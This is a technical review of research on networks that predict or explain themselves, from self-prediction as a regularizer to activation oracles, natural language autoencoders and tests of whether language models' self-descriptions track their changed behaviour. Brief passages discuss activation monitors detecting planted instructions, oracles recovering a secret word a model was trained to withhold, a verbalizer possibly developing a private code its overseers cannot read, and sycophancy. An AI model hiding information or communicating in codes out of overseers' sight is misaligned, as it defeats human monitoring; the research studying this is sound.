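In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the last layer reads the target layer directly. If we leave out the bias, the prediction is â = Wa for some matrix W. The ideal W is the identity matrix I, which copies every activation, so let E = W − I be the deviation from perfect copying. Ignoring the factor w_s/n, the loss for one input is

‖Wa − a‖² = ‖Ea‖².

The team's forum post about the paper, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, derives the gradient of the self-prediction loss with respect to W as 2Eaaᵀ. The gradient with respect to the activation a is 2EᵀEa.

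Suppose a = (1, 2) and W = diag(0.5, 1), so the network predicts 0.5 for the first unit and 2 for the second. Then E = diag(−0.5, 0), the loss is 0.25, and the gradient on the activation is (0.5, 0). A step of size 0.1 lowers the first unit from 1 to 0.95 and leaves the second at 2, because the network already predicts the second unit correctly.

In the same step, the first row of W changes from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.2), so the network now predicts the first unit partly from the second. The new prediction is 0.97 and the actual value is 0.95, an error too small to change the activations much. With many different inputs, this shortcut works only if the two units tend to vary together.

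In general, a small step against this gradient shortens the activation vector as long as any prediction error remains. This is because a·(2EᵀEa) = 2‖Ea‖², which is positive whenever the error Ea is nonzero, although the activations of individual units can still grow.

### Why not copy the layer?

If W = I, the self-prediction loss is zero for every activation, so it no longer pushes the activations to change. Several readers asked whether the network would just learn this copying solution. In the post's appendix, the team answers that W moves towards the identity but typically settles elsewhere, since W − I didn't approach zero during training. They attribute this to a balance between self-prediction and the main task.

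A commenter found this puzzling because the class scores and the predictions use separate rows of the last layer's weights, so copying the activations shouldn't make classification worse. The team replied that gradient descent finds local optima, that the gradients don't point directly at the identity, and that the two tasks interact through their shared activations.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for a linear head. If the activations are held fixed, ‖Ea‖² is a convex function of W, so W can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. But W − I might still not reach zero, for two simpler reasons. One is that the loss only requires Ea to be zero. If some units are always off, or always move together, the predictions can be perfect even when E is large in directions that the activations never take. The other is slow training. With w_s = 1, 512 units and the paper's training settings,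 50 epochs would close only about 60% of the gap between W and I in a direction where the mean squared activation is 0.1.

Copying solves less of the task on CIFAR-10, where the network also has to predict the *input* to its added hidden layer. The last layer can't copy that input and must reconstruct it from the 2,000 units above it.

### Is it just a penalty on large activations?

A commenter in the same thread raised a more serious objection. A network could always predict that its activations are zero, and training could then make the prediction true by shrinking them. The self-prediction task would then be an indirect form of activation regularisation, which adds ‖a‖² to the loss, and the network would not be modelling itself. The commenter suggested testing whether that penalty alone gives the same drop in complexity.

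The team agreed that the two losses are similar. They argued that self-prediction is more complicated because W and the activations change together, and because the gradient on W depends on how the activations vary with one another. They called the proposed comparison a great idea and said they would add it to their plans, but the 2024 paper doesn't include it.

The algebra supports much of the objection. At W = 0, E = −I and the loss is ‖a‖². As W improves, the penalty weakens at a different rate in each direction. The network learns to predict directions with large activations first, so the penalty lasts longest in directions with small activations. A property that the network encodes only faintly could therefore be weakened the most, unless the main task needs it. The commenter also asked about a network that always guesses a fixed vector V. That would penalise any departure from V, so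 it leads to collapse more directly than shrinking everything in proportion.

However, shrinkage alone does not explain the narrower spread of final weights, because with smaller activations the last layer needs larger weights to produce the same class scores. The spread may be narrower because the gradient on each of those weights is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so smaller activations also slow the weights' growth. After 50 epochs, the self-predicting networks might then give less confident answers with about the same accuracy. In that case, the narrow spread would partly reflect slower training, and comparing the networks at equal classification loss would show how much of the effect remains without that difference.

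### The missing controls

The experiments compare self-prediction with no self-prediction, so they can't show which part of it matters. Adding a version with a stop-gradient on the target would help. In the two-unit example, the stop-gradient changes the gradient on the activation from 2EᵀEa to 2WᵀEa, which is (−0.5, 0). The first unit then rises to 1.05 instead of falling to 0.95. If complexity fell both with and without the stop-gradient, the gradient through the target could not be the main cause. A third version could block every gradient from the prediction loss into the activations, so that the prediction outputs act as a probe and don't affect the rest of the network.

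*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) compares training with and without a stop-gradient. The experiment trains LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST with a loss that matches representations of images to representations of their labels. Without the stop-gradient, the loss became extremely low and the representations collapsed. With it, the loss stayed higher, training accuracy settled at a high level, and the representations did not collapse.

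Premakumar and colleagues also didn't measure what the activations still encode. They could have fitted probes for properties that the classifier didn't need, such as the slant of a digit, before and after adding self-prediction. Neither classification accuracy nor the two complexity measures can reveal the loss of such a property.

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) shows why this check is worth making. It trained a small vision transformer to predict hidden layers of a slowly updated copy of itself. When the network predicted only block 12, the loss fell steadily throughout training. But from around epoch 1,000 of 1,200, the network's representations became much worse for classifying images, and their effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions they use) dropped sharply. As the slow copy was updated to follow the network,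 its activations also lost information, which made them easier to predict. Training on blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 together guards against this, because the earlier targets anchor the earlier layers. In Premakumar and colleagues' networks, the classification task provides a partial anchor.

The closest independent test of self-prediction as an added task is in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026). Xie trained small reinforcement learning agents, with about 37,000 parameters, to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. One module predicted the agent's hidden state five steps ahead, and two others tracked confidence, surprise and a sense of elapsed time.

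Over 20 random seeds, the modules gave no significant benefit. In a version of the world where the predators' behaviour changed over time, agents with the modules ate 0.90 pieces of food per death after 50,000 steps, and agents without them ate 1.03 (p = 0.14). Agents that trained the same modules on random targets scored 0.98, and a slightly larger network with no modules scored 1.18. When Xie fed the predicted hidden state into the part of the agent that chooses actions, the score was 1.04, about the same as the 1.03 for agents without the modules.

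The confidence signal barely varied, which Xie describes as a collapse. But no loss trained that signal towards a target of its own, so its flatness is only weak evidence about self-prediction. The self-prediction error did fall during training. The null result fits Premakumar and colleagues' finding that accuracy rarely improves, but it doesn't test their claim that the networks become simpler, because Xie measured performance instead of complexity. Xie's most useful contribution is the two controls, random targets and extra parameters, which the earlier experiments would have needed to show that *self*-prediction in particular was responsible for their results.

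### Networks that predict their weights or their attention

*Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes networks that output their own weights, much as a program called a quine prints its own source code. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted weights. The network can learn another task at the same time.

One training method alternates ordinary gradient descent with "regeneration", which overwrites the network's weights with its own predictions of them. Regeneration sets the target equal to the prediction, the reverse of what relabelling does. It also clearly shows the danger of a trivial solution, because a network whose weights are all zero outputs zeros and so predicts itself perfectly. The paper alternates the two steps to reach a low loss while avoiding this solution.

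Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), two of whom were on Premakumar and colleagues' team, later tested whether self-prediction makes a network easier for other networks to interpret. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, they trained image classifiers to predict their own attention, the scores that determine how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. They then trained a second network to distinguish real attention scores from one of these classifiers from a scrambled version.

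When the classifier had learned to predict its own attention, the second network was right 80.9% of the time if it had also learned self-prediction and 70.6% if it hadn't. With ordinary classifiers, the figures were 54.6% and 52.8%, barely above chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the classifier to predict its attention, as Premakumar and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. Classification accuracy was about the same with and without self-prediction.

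But the two kinds of classifier differed in more than their training loss. The self-predicting ones had extra layers that switched off some attention scores. Farrell and colleagues saved those classifiers' scores after this masking, but saved the ordinary classifiers' scores unmasked. Scrambling a pattern that contains many zeros may leave an obvious trace, so the masking could account for some or all of the difference. Training the masked network with the weight on self-prediction set to zero would separate the effect of masking from that of self-prediction.

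### Predicting what damage would do

A network could also learn how its behaviour would change if someone altered one of its parts. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this self-interventional learning. The system disables some of its components, records how much its output changes, and trains a model to predict the effect of interventions it hasn't tried.

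The main experiments use an artificial circuit of 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski fixed in advance and hid from the learner. The effect of an intervention, C, is the mean squared change in the circuit's output probability, divided by the normal variance of that probability. For two components i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

Suppose disabling either component alone has an effect of 0.01, but disabling both has an effect of 0.30. Then J = 0.28, which indicates that the two are redundant, since each can compensate when the other is disabled. Ranking components by their individual effects would miss this pair.

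Across 30 random seeds, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error on untested pairs from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.63 to 0.88. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the recorded effects among the pairs before training the predictor. The error was 0.074 with the shuffled records and 0.014 with the correct ones, so the predictor had learned which intervention causes which effect, not just the typical size of an effect.

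Other results were weaker. The learner recognised redundant pairs fairly well but largely failed to find pairs that work only in combination. In one experiment, adding the two individual effects gave a lower error on untested pairs than the learned model did (0.004 against 0.027), because most pairs hardly interact. When the system had to choose the least harmful pair to disable, using the learned model was better than choosing at random but not significantly better than adding the individual effects.

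The target doesn't move in these experiments because the circuit never changes. The predictor is a separate set of decision trees, so it is in effect modeling a frozen copy. The experiments cleanly test whether interventions are predictable, but calling the result self-knowledge is generous, because nothing the predictor learns changes the circuit's weights.

Tomaszewski's earlier experiments on image classifiers do change the network. The system predicts which repairs would best protect it against damage, then makes up to seven permanent repairs by duplicating vulnerable units and adjusting the result. A successful repair makes damage to that unit less harmful, so the label measured before the repair can become outdated. Even so, predicted and actual repair values had an average rank correlation of 0.85 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

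Better predictions didn't reliably make the networks more robust. Tomaszewski compared the learned predictor with a system that had the same budget but chose only among repairs it had tried directly. The predictor improved accuracy after damage by 0.55 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, but by 0.03 on CIFAR-10, which is indistinguishable from zero over 82 seeds. Dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training, beat the predictor by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10.

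## Language models trained to explain a frozen copy of themselves

Tomaszewski's circuit stayed the same while the predictor learned about it. A frozen copy is an equally stable target for a language model learning to explain it. Researchers measure the copy once and train the explainer to produce the results. For a question q about the frozen copy with measured answer e, the loss is −log p(e | q), where p(e | q) is the probability that the explainer assigns to e.

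Li and colleagues used this design to test whether a model can learn to describe its own computations, and whether it describes them better than other models trained on the same labels. They call such an advantage privileged access.

### Where the questions and answers come from

The explainers learned three tasks: describing features, predicting the effect of activation patching, and predicting the effect of deleting part of a prompt.

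For feature descriptions, the explainer receives a direction v in the target's residual stream and must describe the inputs that activate it. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary holds about 131,000 directions per layer. Li and colleagues took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing examples of text that activates each direction.

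A direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it can't go into a prompt as text. The team wrote questions such as "What does [v] mean at layer 20?" and inserted the direction, v, in place of a word's embedding. (An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the residual stream, before the first layer.) The explainer's layers then process v as they would a word. If the explainer and the target are different models, a trained matrix called a projection can first convert v into the explainer's coordinates, with a separate projection for each layer of the target.

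Activation patching tests which internal states affect an answer. Suppose the target's input is "Paris is the capital of" and it must choose from a short list of countries. Researchers replace its activation at one token with the activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes from France and, if so, to what. The explainer receives the original sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted vector, and must predict the outcome. Li and colleagues patched a quarter of the layers at a time and balanced the data so that the answer changed in about half the cases.

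The last task, input ablation, uses hint questions like those of Guo and colleagues. The explainer predicts how the frozen target's answer would change without the hint. The task involves no inserted vector, so it concerns the model's behaviour more than its internal states.

### How well the explainers did

The table shows how well different explainers described Llama-3.1-8B. For dictionary directions held out of training, another language model scored each description against the Neuronpedia label. Whole activations have no such label, so their score is 100 times the correlation between the real responses and those predicted from the description.

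| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Held-out directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the same model) | Identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the nearest training direction | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
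| Llama-3.1-8B without training | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on held-out directions but added only 6.4 points on whole activations, which no explainer saw during training. The untrained score is the best of five attempts with v inserted at different strengths, which favors the untrained model. Qwen3-8B did fairly well on held-out directions, but on whole activations it did worse than copying the label of the nearest training direction.

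Freezing the target keeps the labels as accurate as they were at the start, but some were poor to begin with, and relabelling more often with the same method would not have fixed them. When the team examined 100 descriptions that had received a score of zero, they attributed about 44% of the failures to bad labels and about 27% to unexplained errors by the explainer. For example, one direction responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts, but the Neuronpedia label described it as technical terms related to computing.

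On the patching task, Qwen3-8B predicted its own outcomes exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data. On hint removal, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Llama also explained itself better than Qwen explained it, by about seven points on each task.

Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hint removal. Exact match may make the untrained model look worse than it is, because it requires both parts of the prediction to be right. Training raised the model's accuracy on the final answer alone from 18.8% to 71.0% on patching and from 35.3% to 90.6% on hint removal.

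Training on the model's own features also needed few labels. With 1,024 directions per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on held-out directions and 89% on whole activations. That 89% is a score of about 44, barely above the untrained model's 43.3. Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

### Privileged access or similar representations?

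Llama-3-8B is an earlier model with the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and very similar training. It described Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, and the 0.4-point gap was smaller than the standard error. If the advantage came from a model's special access to itself, the older model should have done noticeably worse. Among the trained explainers in the table, those less similar to the target score lower on whole activations. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that explainers do better when their activations line up with the target's.

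A closely related model can explain a target model better than the target explains itself. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on held-out directions, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. The team suggests that the abilities gained from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch in activations. This explanation is plausible, but the result contradicts the team's privileged access hypothesis as stated, that models explain themselves more accurately than other models do.

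Qwen3-8B's near-zero similarity does not necessarily mean that the two models encode different properties. They could encode the same properties along different axes, as the rotation of the residual stream described by Elhage and colleagues illustrates. Their coordinates would then look unrelated until something translated between them. Translation made a large difference for the 70B model, which scored 12.6 on whole activations when its projection started from random numbers and 33.8 when the team first trained the projection to match the two models' activations.

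Li and colleagues report no such head start for Qwen3-8B. Its activations are the same size as Llama's, but they list it among the models that needed a projection and say these projections started from random numbers. A projection between two 4,096-number spaces has about 17 million entries, and the smallest training size had only 1,024 examples per layer to learn it from. Llama may therefore have been more data-efficient partly because Qwen had to learn this projection. With an aligned projection, Qwen would probably score higher than 21.1.

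In the patching experiments, Qwen3-8B's exact-match score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% when the team trained it without giving it the inserted vector. This was still higher than Llama's 54.1% *with* the vector. Most of Qwen's success at predicting its own patching outcomes therefore didn't depend on reading the activation.

On the hint task, an explainer could succeed by working out how it would answer the question without the hint. A copy of Qwen will often give the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong, whereas Llama makes different mistakes. This advantage over other models given equal resources counts as privileged access, but it may come from resembling the target rather than from inspecting any internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access alone would not establish introspection.

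The advantage doesn't appear in every test of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The models judged claims about each other just as well as claims about themselves. One possible reason for the difference is that these were yes/no claims, whereas the hint task requires the exact answer to a particular question. General patterns in the training data might be enough to judge a yes/no claim, while resemblance to the target might help more in predicting an exact answer.

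In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's original states add when the reader and the target are the same model. They attached a LoRA adapter that switches on only after the model has answered and then predicts whether a hint or a planted instruction changed that answer. The adapter can use everything the unmodified model computed.

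For comparison, they had the model reread altered versions of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or the same text in a different chat format, and trained a separate adapter on the states from each version. The original states improved the AUROC (the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one) by up to 0.014 over the best alternative. The benefit was larger where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, which is consistent with the original states containing something that the text did not. Even so, most of the information needed for these predictions was available from similar text.

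### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also learns from a frozen model, but it answers questions instead of producing one fixed kind of description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on copies of four models, always collecting the activations from the model without the adapter. For example, the frozen model might read a film review, and the oracle would receive some of the resulting activations with the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"

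They insert each activation v after the oracle's second layer, at a placeholder token whose own activation is h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. This puts activations from different layers on the same scale, so the oracle needs no separate calibration for each layer.

The labels come from text rather than from interpretability tools. The training set of about a million examples includes questions about the instructions a model was given, classification questions, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. These labels would stay true even if the target's weights changed, but freezing the target ensures that the activations the oracle learns to read don't change during training.

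Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on fine-tuned versions of the targets, without retraining the oracles. In one test, the targets had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. In another, the target had learned facts about fictional people, and its prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered questions about these people correctly about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. An oracle can therefore still read some information after its target changes, although these changes were narrow and the oracle was usually wrong.

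One might expect an oracle to do better if researchers retrained it on the changed model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite with the secret-word game. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on the game, kept each copy fixed, and trained an oracle on it. For copies that had learned only to play the game and give clues, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the *same* secret only 35%. (The 94% is much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21% partly because the tests differ: their models were versions of Gemma that had also trained on a large amount of ordinary chat.)

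Probes could detect the secret word inside the oracle even when the oracle failed to name it. The oracle had probably learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question. Keeping the target fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that an oracle will report what the activations contain.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders need no labels because they check a description against the activation itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account of the method for general readers, describes the target model as "a frozen copy of the original language model". The method trains two more copies of the model together. The activation verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the activation reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

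The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate words and the gradient can't pass through them. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

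Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training was unstable when both modules started as plain copies of the target, so they first trained the modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exact. On Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised this from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. At 0.71, the squared error is 29% of what it would be from guessing the average.

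Freezing the target is important because the objective rewards only reconstruction. If gradients also reached the target, training could reduce the loss by making its activations more alike and so easier to describe. Stop-gradients help prevent this kind of collapse in image models. With the target fixed, training can change only the two readers.

The verbalizer could still find unhelpful solutions, such as quoting the original text or developing a private code that only the reconstructor understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. But they found that the descriptions often contain false details, although the general themes are more reliable.

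Better reconstruction also doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested them during training. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a passage of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more.

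The same work shows why developers might want a separate reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period, either from the text or from a verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations on that text. The model guessed better from the descriptions with almost every wording of the question. The activations seem to hold information that the model doesn't use when asked directly, though the verbalizer may have added some inferences.

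### What remains unknown about the trained copy

Li and colleagues caution that explaining a frozen copy isn't strictly self-explanation. This applies to all these methods, because an accurate description of the copy may be false of the trained model that writes it. Suppose the original Qwen3-8B would answer C without the hint, and the trained explainer predicts C. If training has changed the explainer so that it would now answer D, its prediction is false of itself, but the test still marks it as correct. Guo and colleagues have tested the separate question of whether explanations follow such changes.

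In feature descriptions, activation oracles and autoencoders, researchers also choose the activation and insert it into the explainer's input. A high score shows that the explainer can interpret supplied vectors from a model like itself, but not that it can report its own states during an ordinary conversation, when nobody has extracted them.

Adapters can narrow the gap between the explainer and the deployed model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a LoRA explainer scored 50.6 on whole activations, slightly above the 49.7 of the fully trained one, so keeping the original weights intact did not make the descriptions worse. Oldfield and colleagues go further by switching the adapter on only after the model has answered, so a probe fitted to the original model would still work while the model writes its answer.

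## Language models whose self-descriptions are tested after they change

Researchers need questions that the original and trained models answer differently to find out which of the two the trained model is describing. Experiments with a frozen copy, like those of Li and colleagues, don't show this because they score every description against the original.

### GPT-4o after a second round of fine-tuning

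In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They first trained GPT-4o on about 30,000 questions about its own answers. For example, the model saw a prompt asking for the next country in a list and had to predict, without written reasoning, the second character of the answer it would give. Training raised its average accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%.

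They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked the model about itself. If GPT-4o used to continue a list with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", its prediction of that word's second character should change from "o" to "h".

To find out whether it did, they used held-out prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed. Binder and colleagues report how often the predictions matched each version:

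| Property predicted | Matches old behaviour | Matches new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Whether the answer is among given options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Overall average | 21.7% | 35.4% |

The overall average is lower than the mean of the five rows, presumably because it covers other properties too. The predictions fit the new behaviour better than the old in every row, but the size of the effect is easy to misread. Ethical stance is a yes/no property, so where old and new behaviour differ, every prediction must match one of them, and guessing would score 50%. Overall, about 43% of predictions matched neither the old behaviour nor the new.

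Fine-tuning might have made the model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. To check, Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that guessing the most common answer worked equally well for both versions of the model. The predictions still matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out the answer it would give and then identifying the requested property. Since this would use the current weights, the prediction would update without new labels. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't compose a whole story in the computation that produces one token.

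The result held for GPT-4 but was weak for GPT-3.5. It also depended on the change being small, since the models lost their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this forgetting, but the team left them out to keep the experiment simple.

Self-prediction gave no advantage on sycophancy. Llama 70B was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate. Developers have more use for a warning about sycophancy than for a prediction of a response's second character.

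### Old labels and new behaviour

Guo and colleagues studied behaviour that shifts during self-description training itself. They measured the original model once and kept those labels throughout. Their loss is

−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is the explanation loss from the frozen-copy experiments. The second penalises the model for answering an ordinary prompt x differently from the original model. Here p₀ and p are the two models' probabilities for each answer y, and KL measures how far apart those probabilities are. The weight λ was usually 1.

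They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks, updating all its weights:

- **Hints.** This is the hint-removal task, with 14,042 exam questions.
- **Moral judgements.** The model reads a Reddit post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, and predicts whether its verdict depends on an instruction that presents the story in the first or third person. There are 24,966 posts.
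- **Refusals.** The model predicts whether it would still refuse or comply with a request if it had not been told the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher. Training used about 23,400 requests, some harmful and some harmless.

After training, they measured the model's behaviour again on held-out questions and scored each explanation against both the original and the current behaviour. They call it "introspective coupling" when explanations fit the current behaviour better than the original.

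On the hint questions, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. The gap comes entirely from questions where the correct explanation differs between the two versions of the model. On those questions, the explanations matched the current behaviour rather than the original 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

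Without the penalty (λ = 0), the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one on all three tasks. Behaviour also moved further from the original. On the hints task, a penalty of λ = 0.005 was enough to make the explanations fit current behaviour better again.

Because these questions are held out, the model has no memorised labels for them and answers with a general method it has learned. It could imitate the original model's pattern of answers or work out what it would do itself, and either method would fit most of its training labels. While its behaviour stays close to the original model's, the second method gives almost as low a loss as the first and can reuse computation the model already has. After a large drift, the second method no longer fits the labels.

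### Are the new behaviours just easier to explain?

A model could score well by drifting towards behaviour that is easy to describe, such as ignoring every hint. Guo and colleagues checked the distribution of answers and found that every category in the original distribution was still present. The model was also accurate both when its answer depended on the hint and when it didn't, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) above 88%.

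To test whether the new behaviour was easier to learn in some less obvious way, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. This second model explained the first with 78.5% accuracy, the same accuracy the first model had when explaining the original. The first model explained itself with 88% accuracy, so this higher score did not come from its behaviour being easier to learn. The second model also explained itself better than it explained the first.

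The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 14–18% on the three tasks, even with examples in its prompt. Coupling on hints also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

However, these tests give the model considerable help. The question identifies the hint and asks what would happen without it, so the model never has to discover which part of a prompt influenced its answer. The refusal data also contained almost no cases where removing the statement about the user's role turned compliance into refusal, and the model never learned to predict that outcome.

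### How closely must the labels match?

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. In the experiment with relabelling at every step, they controlled this agreement by varying the share of false labels. Explanations fitted the model's current behaviour better when at least 70% of labels were true. At 60% or below, they fitted neither the current nor the original behaviour well. The model's behaviour moved far from the original at every share, so coupling did not require it to stay close.

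That experiment measures only how many false labels training can tolerate. It doesn't show how stale labels lead to accurate reports, because the true labels described the current model and the explanations would be expected to do the same. The 70% threshold also depends on the training settings. The team used five times their normal learning rate because at the normal rate even many false labels did little damage.

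A test with labels from another model is more informative. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's explanations with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still penalising departures from Qwen's original answers. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. But accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's.

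This is hard to reconcile with a general 70% minimum. One possible reason is that Llama's labels are wrong about Qwen in systematic ways, whereas the false labels in the other experiment were random. The lower learning rate may matter too.

Two further results don't fit the hypothesis, as the team acknowledges. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from its original behaviour, which should have weakened coupling, but the advantage for current behaviour grew because accuracy fell faster for the original behaviour than for the current one. When the team trained LoRA adapters instead of the full model, behaviour still drifted, but the advantage was absent or slightly negative at ranks up to 80. It appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256. (Rank is the width of an adapter's two thin matrices, which limits how complex a change it can make.) A developer who uses a small adapter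 to save memory might therefore end up with a model that describes the original model's behaviour rather than its own.

### Do reports and answers share a computation?

If the model explains its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it, an intervention that changes the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied activations from one question into the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation.

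The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original. The positions that mattered for the answer had thus become the ones that mattered for the explanation. Both outputs depend on the hint, so some correlation is expected, but that can't explain the rise from 0.20.

The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give *without* the hint, which is the answer its explanation has to name. For that answer, the effects were correlated when the team copied activations from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer wouldn't, but not in the other direction. The team has no explanation for the difference. This version of the test is also noisier because the patched tokens differ between the two questions.

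These measurements use activations, but the model doesn't describe an activation in any of the experiments. Guo and colleagues say they study "behavioral introspection" and don't claim that models have complete access to their internal computations. The results therefore don't show whether descriptions of activations would keep up with training.

There is some reason to expect coupling there too, because the later layers have to read the earlier layers' current encoding to do their ordinary work. A description that used the same computation would therefore follow a change in encoding. But the hint task makes this reuse unusually easy, because the question includes the whole original prompt and the model can work out its current answer as it reads. A question about what a direction means gives the model no text to rerun.

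### Behaviour learned without a description

In the experiments so far, behaviour drifted as a side effect. Developers also teach models new behaviour deliberately, usually through examples that never describe it. A model fine-tuned on such examples to make risky choices can then describe itself as risk-seeking. The model may have access to its own tendency, or the training may have instilled both the tendency and a habit of claiming it.

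More detailed preferences give a stricter test. Researchers can fine-tune GPT-4o to choose between flats, loans or holidays by assigning a random weight to each attribute, such as natural light or quiet surroundings. The model can then report those weights fairly accurately. Further training on such reports makes them more accurate, including for decisions that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions so that the first or second word of its response was one of 50 randomly generated labels. They then asked the model to predict its first or second word, a type of question that never appeared in the fine-tuning. Its predictions shifted towards the words it had learned to produce.

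This shift does not require the model to inspect itself. If training has linked a question to the word "river", "river" may become more likely whenever that question appears, including inside a question about the model's own response. Naphade and colleagues similarly describe the result as an association between prompts and answers that carries over to introspective questions. They also restricted the model's output to the 50 labels, which makes the effect easier to detect but gives little evidence about what the model would report unprompted.

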